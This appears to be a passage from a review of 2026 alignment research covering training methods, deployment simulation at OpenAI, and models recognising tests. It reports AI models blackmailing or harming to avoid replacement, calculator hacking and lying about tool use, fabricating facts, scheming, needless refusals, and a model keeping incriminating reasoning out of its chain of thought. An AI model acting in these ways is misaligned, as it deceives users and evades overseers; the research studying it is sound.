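5. Write a response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section, and rewrite the response to follow it more closely.

The researchers left out some steps to find out which ones mattered. Without step 4, the misconduct rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full process. Without step 6, it was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

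Step 4 was partly meant to make the users more realistic. According to Claude's guidance, real people rarely introduce themselves by name, organise their messages neatly or explain all the background. The attempt only partly worked. The power grid architect's message, which the researchers picked at random as an example, is more than 200 words long.

The people in the honeypot tests are invented, like those in the model-written training scenarios, so the tests can't show whether realistic training prompts would improve a model's behaviour with real people. The results therefore don't rule out a benefit from realistic prompts, even when the answers are already good.

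The advice data was also less independent of the tests than it looks. Before Claude wrote any scenarios, the researchers told it they were worried about an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The conversations looked nothing like the tests, but they taught lessons that the researchers had chosen with the same failure in mind. The experiment is strong evidence that a lesson taught through conversation can affect how a model acts. It is weaker evidence that the method would prevent a failure nobody had anticipated, although the result on the broader audit is encouraging.

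### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried synthetic document training, which replaces example conversations with model-written texts about how an AI behaves or should behave. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other documents about its constitution, and stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a model on these before it had learned to be an assistant, then trained it on a small set of ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation.

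Training on a large, well-made collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% above, because they come from the blackmail test alone and from models that had received much less alignment training. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and many showed a character handling an ordinary difficult conversation, for example by setting a boundary or staying calm. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens, so more documents might have reduced it further.

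Later training can undo earlier lessons, so the team tested whether the effects of document training lasted. They took several versions of a small Claude model, some with document training and one without, and trained them all with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions with document training behaved better at the start and continued to do so. However, they gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, because they had learned what Claude is supposed to value without fully adopting those values.

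### Rewarding good traits

OpenAI got similar results by rewarding good answers in model-written conversations, without synthetic documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write conversations that each tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 domains. Each conversation came with its own criteria for scoring the reply. In one conversation, a user wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visitor arrives in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet's software for the sake of appearances.

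These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was standard training data. A second model received only standard data and the same amount of computing. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered subjects from deception to medical advice. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

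In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues drew the whole 5% from conversations about health, then tested the model on other subjects. It did better than the standard model on 17 of 19 tests, by an average of 11.3 points. One test used programming problems that a model can only pass by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Conversely, a model whose extra conversations excluded health and science still improved on health tests.

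Another control used the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness and following instructions. It produced no significant gain on any of the ten tests examined, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven. As with Anthropic's advice conversations, the benefit came mostly from which responses the training encouraged rather than from the situations themselves.

Some of the improvement may come from refusing more often, since a model can easily pass a test that tempts it to misbehave by refusing. The refusal rate on the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this by comparing scores only on questions that neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

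However, seven of those 20 tests measured the traits that the training had rewarded, using new conversations from the same source. Across the other 13, the average gain was only 0.06. On a test of scheming, the two models scored almost the same once refusals were excluded (0.549 and 0.551). Refusals therefore seem to explain some, but not all, of the transfer.

Refusals also rose in ordinary chats, from 1.5% to 2.7%, or 12 more per thousand conversations. If most of these extra refusals are unnecessary, they could harm users more than the rare failures that the training prevents.

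### Explaining the rules before giving examples

Two other projects tested whether chat-style training could improve how agents behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that discuss its spec (the developer's written description of how it should behave) and the reasons behind the spec, then on example conversations. The document stage, called midtraining, comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and is meant to influence what the model learns from the conversations.

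In one demonstration, two copies of a small model were trained on identical conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

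The researchers then applied the method to a more serious problem, self-preservation. They wrote a spec about it, trained two open models on documents about the spec, and added simple conversations with one user message and one reply. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and could do harm to prevent this. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. A strong alternative method used conversations that included reasoning about the spec, without the documents, and lowered misconduct to 48% and 14%. With enough of those conversations, it did as well in one of the two models, so the documents may matter most when good examples are scarce.

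In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a model produces its own alignment training. Given a spec and a short list of subjects, the model invents pairs of dilemmas that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action. It writes criteria for a good answer, checks and revises its own tasks, and grades the answers used to train it. The training consists only of dilemmas, each described in a single message.

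Misconduct by email agents fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks with tools, the harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100, while performance on harmless tasks stayed the same. Checking and revising the training tasks reduced misconduct further. In the reinforcement learning version of the method, misconduct was 20.3% after training on the model's first drafts and 9.0% after training on the revised tasks.

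These large gains call for the same caution as Anthropic's. Li and colleagues wrote their spec to address self-preservation, which the email test measures, and Zhang and colleagues adapted theirs partly from it. The improvement on AgentHarm, which the spec addresses less directly, was much smaller.

### When documents made little difference

Interest in document training grew after *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AIs behaving badly. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

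The researchers' test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers also had other models write documents about AIs in similar situations. For each of these questions, the AI chose well in about 2,800 documents and badly in about as many others.

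On these questions, a model trained without such documents chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding the good documents, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. On the remaining questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text also reduced the rate on the first set of questions, but only to 31%.

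The difference remained after standard assistant training. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good documents chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary version 34%. But these small models couldn't handle agentic tests, and their training didn't include the reinforcement learning on reasoning that newer models receive.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment that filled both gaps. The company trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, or about 340 million tokens. It trained a second copy on the same number of bad documents and a third on neither set. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

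On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on good documents did best of the three and the one trained on bad documents did worst, as expected, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most of the chat tests, the two document-trained models scored about the same. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. On agentic tests, which included chances to break rules secretly or cheat at coding, the three models' average scores were indistinguishable. Further reinforcement learning did more for alignment than either set of documents.

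### What could reconcile the results?

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both found an effect on questions close to the documents, and Tice and colleagues did not test agents. OpenAI also found one clear benefit outside those questions. In a version of Anthropic's blackmail test, models trained on good documents behaved better than models trained on bad ones, so a team that ran only this test would have reported a success.

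The remaining difference is most likely due to the training that came after the documents. Anthropic followed its documents with chats and reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, while Li and colleagues followed theirs with conversations that illustrated the spec. OpenAI deliberately left out this kind of training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on both documents and conversations had a much larger effect than training on either alone.

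*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence in an invented world where a model assigns trading runs to crews. The model can follow a charter based on fairness or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the policies disagreed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a tester who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

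Baines and colleagues' other experiments help explain OpenAI's result. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's rules, the documents only partly taught the other two: compliance with those two rose from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Replacing the examples with reinforcement learning reduced the documents' benefit from 34 percentage points to 8. OpenAI's models also went through reinforcement learning, and nothing in it demonstrated the behaviour the documents described. The setting is simple, and Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once, but their results fit the pattern across the larger studies.

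The content of the documents may matter too. Tice and colleagues' documents show AIs choosing between two actions, while Anthropic's describe a whole character and its principles. None of these studies trained the same model on both kinds, so we can't separate the effect of content from that of the other differences. The amount of text is a less likely explanation, since OpenAI used about as much as Anthropic did.

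Timing is harder to judge. OpenAI suggested that documents might work better earlier in training, and Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found some support for this. They inserted short moral reflections, written in the assistant's voice, into about 10% of the documents used to train small models. The models made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas when the reflections appeared throughout pretraining, but not when they appeared only near the end. The late reflections did make the models better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

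Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as including them throughout, with bad choice rates of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in their smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Minder and colleagues' larger model had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than Tice and colleagues' models.

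### Do the tests resemble real use?

All of these studies test models in situations that differ from the training in some way, often under the label "out-of-distribution". The table shows how much changed between training and testing, and how rarely the tests used anything from real users.

| Study | Training situations | Test situations | Tests from real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Users facing dilemmas; documents and stories | Agents tempted to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone; broad audit | No |
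| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Conversations targeting 15 traits | 53 tests, from deception to medical advice | 16 of 53 |
| Li and colleagues | Documents about a spec, then short chats | Email agent that may be replaced | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Dilemmas in a single message | Email agent; harmful tool use; power-seeking; sycophancy | No |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AIs facing dilemmas | Questions with two options | No |
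| OpenAI | The same kind of documents | Questions with two options; chat and agentic tests | One, with adversarially chosen conversations |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents about a fictional charter, then examples | Choices between fair and cheap crews | No |
| Minder and colleagues | Reflections inserted into ordinary text | Questions about principles; dilemmas with two options | No |

The test situations differed substantially from the training ones. Some models trained on conversations behaved better when using tools, and others trained on health cheated less at coding. Memorised answers alone would not easily explain this. But most of these experiments used invented situations for both training and testing.

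Invented dilemmas on different subjects still have a lot in common. The text usually contains all the relevant facts, the temptation is easy to spot, and one option is clearly more principled. A model could learn to take the principled option in stories like that. It would then improve on most tests that use invented dilemmas, but it would not necessarily behave better in a long coding session, where the temptation might be to say that a program works despite having skipped a check. The model might also behave well in a story because it recognises the story as a test.

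The tests also overlap between studies. Kutasov, Li, Zhang, Jagadeesh and their colleagues, as well as OpenAI, used versions of the same family of scenarios, which Anthropic published in 2025. Large improvements reported by several teams confirm that training can improve behaviour in these scenarios, but they are much weaker evidence that it does so in other situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found that scores on different tests were only weakly correlated, at 0.11 on average, so a model's result on one test is a poor predictor of its result on another.

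The best evidence about real use comes from the 16 tests by Jagadeesh and colleagues that used production data. The trained model did better on 14 of them, so the benefits weren't confined to invented situations. But the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests. We can work out the average gain on the other 37:

(53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) / 37 ≈ 11.5 points

The gain was therefore about three times as large on tests without production data, so a developer shouldn't expect the full average gain to appear in use. This difference doesn't prove that the training works less well on real conversations, because the two groups of tests measure different things and may leave different amounts of room for improvement. The 16 tests also include user-reported data, and people are more likely to report a conversation when it goes wrong.

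OpenAI's study of document training included a production-deception test, built from ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI chose conversations in which a model reliably behaved deceptively when it wrote the final reply again. The model under test writes its own reply to each conversation, and another model reads its chain of thought for signs of deception. Because the requests and their wording come from real people, a model can't do well just by recognising an invented dilemma. Models trained on good documents scored about the same on this test as models trained on bad ones.

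The comparison is useful because both models faced the same difficult conversations. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they tend to produce deception, so the scores don't measure how often a model deceives people in general. The training could also have effects that this test misses, such as more refusals in ordinary conversations.

A more direct experiment would train two models identically except for their model-written scenarios, and have both reply to the same random sample of recent conversations. The sample would need to be large. Suppose the training halved the rate of a failure that occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies. With two independent samples and the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 235,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

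## Can tests built from real conversations forecast behaviour after release?

To find out how often a model will misbehave, a developer needs to see its replies to a large random sample of what users ask. Deployment simulation lets developers do this before release by replaying conversations that users had with an earlier model. Williams and colleagues used it at OpenAI to forecast how often three ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what the models did.

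### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation prefix, which ends with that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
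4. For each kind of misbehaviour, write instructions for a grader model and freeze them.
5. Count the replies that each grader flags, and publish the rates as forecasts.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asks GPT-5.2 how to budget for a holiday in Japan, gets an answer, and then asks what 300,000 yen is worth in pounds today. If the researchers randomly draw the yen question, they keep both of the user's messages and the answer about the budget. They delete GPT-5.2's reply about the yen and everything after it. Software has already removed names and other identifying details.

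GPT-5.4 then answers the question about the yen. It might use an old exchange rate from memory, do the sum in its browser tool, and reply as if it had looked up today's rate. The grader for that kind of deception flags the reply. If the grader flags 17 replies in a million, the forecast is 1.7 per 100,000. After release, the same grader checks a sample of GPT-5.4's replies to real users.

Three members of the team, Williams, Raymond and Carroll, had described an earlier version in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that this earlier work could predict whether misbehaviour would rise very sharply. The card also contains a first set of published forecasts, which OpenAI used mainly to check that the new model was not much worse than the old one.

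### The test on GPT-5 models

The study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of how people use these models.

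The forecasts cover 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing the result of a tool. Each category has one forecast for each of three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes 60 forecasts to check.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts in March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

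The researchers compared deployment simulation with two simpler methods. One uses hard prompts OpenAI picks from its logs. The other assumes the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one.

### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

The hard prompts cover only disallowed content. In that group, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in seven.

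The two methods gave different results in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these concerned extremism. None of the models had failed any hard prompts about extremism, so the prompts predicted no direction, which counted as a miss. The extremism rates are also based on very few replies. For example, GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 corresponds to about four replies in the sample. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven.

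In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times. Both results are close to chance, as expected when a rate barely changes.

### Predicting the rate itself

Across all 60 forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is 2 or 200. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15.

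These figures are less impressive than they look. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, and over such a wide range even rough forecasts correlate highly, as did the size estimates of Brunswik's student. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have worked about as well as the simulation. The published rates for the 20 categories give this forecast a correlation of about 0.87 with the real rates, compared with 0.88 for the simulation, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

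Williams and colleagues had planned a formal test of whether the simulation was more accurate than each of the simpler methods. It uses a score that penalises a forecast for making the real outcome look unlikely. When misbehaviour is rare, a forecast *f* for a category whose real rate turns out to be *r* has an extra penalty, compared with a perfect forecast, of approximately:

penalty = *r* × ln(*r*/*f*) − *r* + *f*

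After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. They had miscalculated the estimates from hard prompts and entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting these mistakes made the simulation look worse in both comparisons. The table gives the results at each stage. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it had no real advantage.

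| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Better than hard prompts | Better than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 7 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.13) | 11 of 20 categories (*p* = 0.64) |
| April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) |
| April, with the mistakes corrected | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) |

The simulation scored slightly better on average than the assumption of no change in the second row and slightly worse in the other two, but no difference was statistically significant. The simulation probably forecasts better than the hard prompts, but Williams and colleagues say that the final result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers converted failure rates on them into rates in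 real use by fitting a line through the results of just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

The simulation's overall score averages some very good forecasts with some very bad ones. The table shows the three categories in which its forecasts improved most on the assumption of no change, followed by the three in which they were worse than that assumption by the widest margin.

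| Replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they actually became more common. The penalty depends heavily on frequent categories like these. By the formula above, underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 added about 40 times as much to the penalty as underestimating extremism by a factor of 3.5, which may not match a developer's priorities.

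### Is it fair to look only at large changes?

OpenAI argues that the categories that matter most before a release are those whose rates will change a lot. In eight of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than an assumption of no change did. It came closer in three of the other nine categories.

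A developer who assumes no change gets no warning of one, so a method that sometimes gives a warning is useful. But dividing the categories this way favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large. It also requires knowing which changes happened, and before a release a developer knows only which ones the simulation predicts.

The simulation has a mixed record of predicting large changes between models. In eight of the 20 categories, its forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of these. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted a large improvement, but the real rate rose. The only large increase it predicted, in lying about tools, did happen. This is a small set of forecasts for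 one model, but it gives a reason to be more suspicious of predicted improvements than of predicted increases.

The direction forecasts did better partly because the researchers compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate instead of its real one. If the simulation underestimates harassment by a similar amount for both models, the error mostly cancels out. A developer could correct the forecasts in a similar way by multiplying the old model's real rate by the simulated change. For harassment, this raises the forecast from 36.5 to about 54 per 100,000, closer to the real rate of 63.4. But across the nine categories with published figures, it would have made about as many forecasts worse as better.

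### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The holiday example above would be a case of this. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developer wanted. It is deceptive because users may think the model has checked a source when it has only done arithmetic.

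The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, where it was more common than any other misalignment in the study. By GPT-5.2 it had fallen to 11 per 100,000. The simulation predicted a further fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. This category accounts for most of the gap between the simulation's average score and the score from assuming no change, but the simulation would still do slightly worse without it.

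Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replaying old conversations with a new model can reveal kinds of misbehaviour the old model never showed. After GPT-5.1 was released, Williams and colleagues simulated its release by having it reply in past conversations with GPT-5 users, then ran their automated audit on the replies. The audit found calculator hacking, so it would have alerted OpenAI if it had been run before release. A developer relying on a fixed list of tests would have needed to think of calculator hacking in advance.

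This is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit. They know of no other significant new misalignment in these ChatGPT conversations, so they had no other known case to test the audit against.

They also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, found no new kind of misalignment, and concluded that none occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and very probably at least ten times. But the conclusion also assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more, and one known success is too little evidence for that.

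### Why the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things from the old one. It can also be wrong because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product, even when the conversation is the same. The researchers separated these two errors by running a further simulation after GPT-5.4's release, in which GPT-5.4 replied again to its own users. Let *F* be the original forecast, based on GPT-5.2's conversations, *S* the rate in this further simulation, and *R* the real rate. Then:

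*R*/*F* = (*R*/*S*) × (*S*/*F*)

*R*/*S* measures the error from the test environment, since both rates come from the same model and the same mix of conversations. *S*/*F* measures the error from the change in conversations, since only the conversations differ. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel out, so a forecast can be accurate even when both errors are large.

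Across the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the change in conversations never produced an error larger than a factor of about 2.5, which would have been the largest error if the test environment had been perfect. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of about 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight.

This was surprising, since the obvious worry about replaying old conversations is that users' requests will have changed. It is good news for the method, because a developer can fix a test environment but can't know in advance what users will ask. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that runs ChatGPT, and they have since changed this. Some of the problem will be harder to remove, because a browser tool gives different results from one day to the next, and an agent that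 edits files or sends messages needs an imitation of the systems it acts on. Conversations may also change more than they did in this study, where all the models were versions of GPT-5. Users may ask for very different things when a model gains a major new ability.

Rates changed from week to week even when the model stayed the same. In a typical category, this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' requests may not be the only cause. Still, the variation suggests that developers should replay the most recent conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled from a longer period, and their conversations with GPT-5.2 ended on 31 January, more than a month before GPT-5.4's release.

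OpenAI used the method again before the problems were solved. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes new forecasts but calls the procedure "still experimental" and warns of "sometimes significant biases". The system card for GPT-5.6 includes separate forecasts for ChatGPT and for internal use. Many of that card's examples of misbehaviour came from deployment simulation, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

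### What the graders count

Every rate in the study, including those measured after release, is the share of replies that a grader model flagged. The graders were copies of GPT-5 with fixed instructions. Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the comparison can't reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

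False alarms are a particular problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all of these but also flags 20 harmless replies. The reported rate is 40 per 100,000. If the next model misbehaves half as often and the number of false alarms stays the same, the reported rate falls to 30, a drop of 25% when the true drop is 50%.

Forecasts from real conversations appear to raise some false alarms. Those for GPT-5.5 showed an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI believes that some of the flags were mistakes caused by removing personal details from the conversations, and that these mistakes may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. Tests on hard prompts can also raise false alarms. GPT-5.5 scored poorly on hate because of requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

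Measured rates also depend on how misbehaviour is defined. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of replies. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2's rates for the eight kinds of deception add up to about 0.95%, which is the highest its overall rate could be. The two figures come from different samples and use different definitions, so both could be right, but a reader can't take either as *the* rate of deception.

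Another weakness is that, for most of the deception categories, the grader relies on the model's chain of thought. For example, it counts a reply as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would score better without becoming more honest. This may already affect some comparisons. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra also did better on other alignment tests, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

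### One reply at a time

In deployment simulation, the new model writes a single reply that continues a conversation with the old model. If the new model tends to become more flattering over a long conversation, the simulation may miss this, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. The simulation stops after the new reply, so it also can't show how users would respond or what the new model would do next.

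In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though they give no figures. Longer simulations would also need a model to play the user, which would bring back the problems with simulated users. The further simulation of GPT-5.4 is somewhat reassuring, because its earlier replies came from GPT-5.4 itself and the rates changed by a factor of no more than about 2.5.

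Some kinds of harm develop slowly. Emotional reliance, for example, covers replies that encourage users to depend on the model in harmful ways. Its forecast rate was 10.6 per 100,000 and its real rate was 32.1, one of the largest errors in the study. Using single replies may have contributed to this error, but the published results don't separate that effect from other faults in the simulation. For emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, OpenAI also runs tests in which a model plays the user through a long conversation and tries to draw out bad replies. Those tests can reveal problems that build up over time, but they don't measure how often the problems occur.

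A developer can avoid both the old prefixes and the missing follow-up messages by giving the new model to a small share of users. OpenAI obtained its 1.6% figure for GPT-5.2 by monitoring the model's reasoning during an A/B test before the full release. In such a test, the conversations are real throughout and the tools work as they do in the product. Any harm is also real, so a developer would want to run a simulation first.

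## Do models behave differently because they recognise invented tests?

Invented conversations often contain many more signs of a test than real ones do. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers worry about it because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

### The right topic with the wrong details

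Suppose a developer invents a mailbox to test how an agent handles confidential email. The mailbox has nine messages, all relevant to the scenario, and the second contains a password the agent shouldn't use. A real mailbox would be full of newsletters, duplicate invitations and unrelated complaints. The test has the right topic, but its details rarely occur together in real use. More mailboxes invented in the same way would have the same problem.

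This is a sampling problem, and a simple formula shows how it can distort a result. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let *f*₁ be its failure rate in those runs and *f*₀ its failure rate in the others:

failure rate on the test = *a* × *f*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *f*₀

In real use, a model seldom has reason to suspect a test, so its failure rate is close to *f*₀, the rate when it doesn't recognise a test. For example, two models might both fail 10% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 1% of the time when they do. If the older model recognises the test in 2% of runs, it fails 9.8% of all test runs. If the newer one recognises it in 60% of runs, it fails 4.6%. The measured failure rate falls by about half, but users would see no improvement because both models still fail about 10% of the time in real use.

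### Three measures of recognition

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. First, they gave a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, they had a monitor search the model's chain of thought for unprompted statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, they looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model's work. Metagaming can occur without any conclusion about whether the model is in a test, for example when its reasoning covers whether hidden checks will run on its code.

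| | Labelled a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
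| OpenAI's private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

On all three measures, simulated conversations were close to real ones and far from the alignment tests. The first measure mostly picked up obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations that the detector mislabelled, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

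The first column shows that the transcripts contain clues, but not that the model used them while working. GPT-5.2 almost never reasoned about grading when answering competition mathematics questions, even though its copy classified nearly all of those transcripts as tests. The clues may also be weaker in other comparisons. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge transcripts from 13 benchmarks and reported scores above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

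The 26.8% in the second column comes mostly from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, that supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming runs. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 43.7% of those runs. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, it never mentioned one. Giving all 15 tests equal weight would reduce the average to about 4.5%, still far above the rate in real conversations.

The comparison also slightly favours deployment simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations instead of a predecessor's. The difference doesn't seem to have mattered much for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would mention being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 2.2.

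### Clues in the task and clues in the surroundings

OpenAI's tests differed from ordinary ChatGPT use in both subject and format, so the comparison can't show which difference led models to recognise the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, separated the two in a study of AI research assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the environment, such as unconvincing tool results.

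They started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and invents the results of another model's tool calls. They found that it often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They therefore built a version that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to create two sets of transcripts to compare with real ones:

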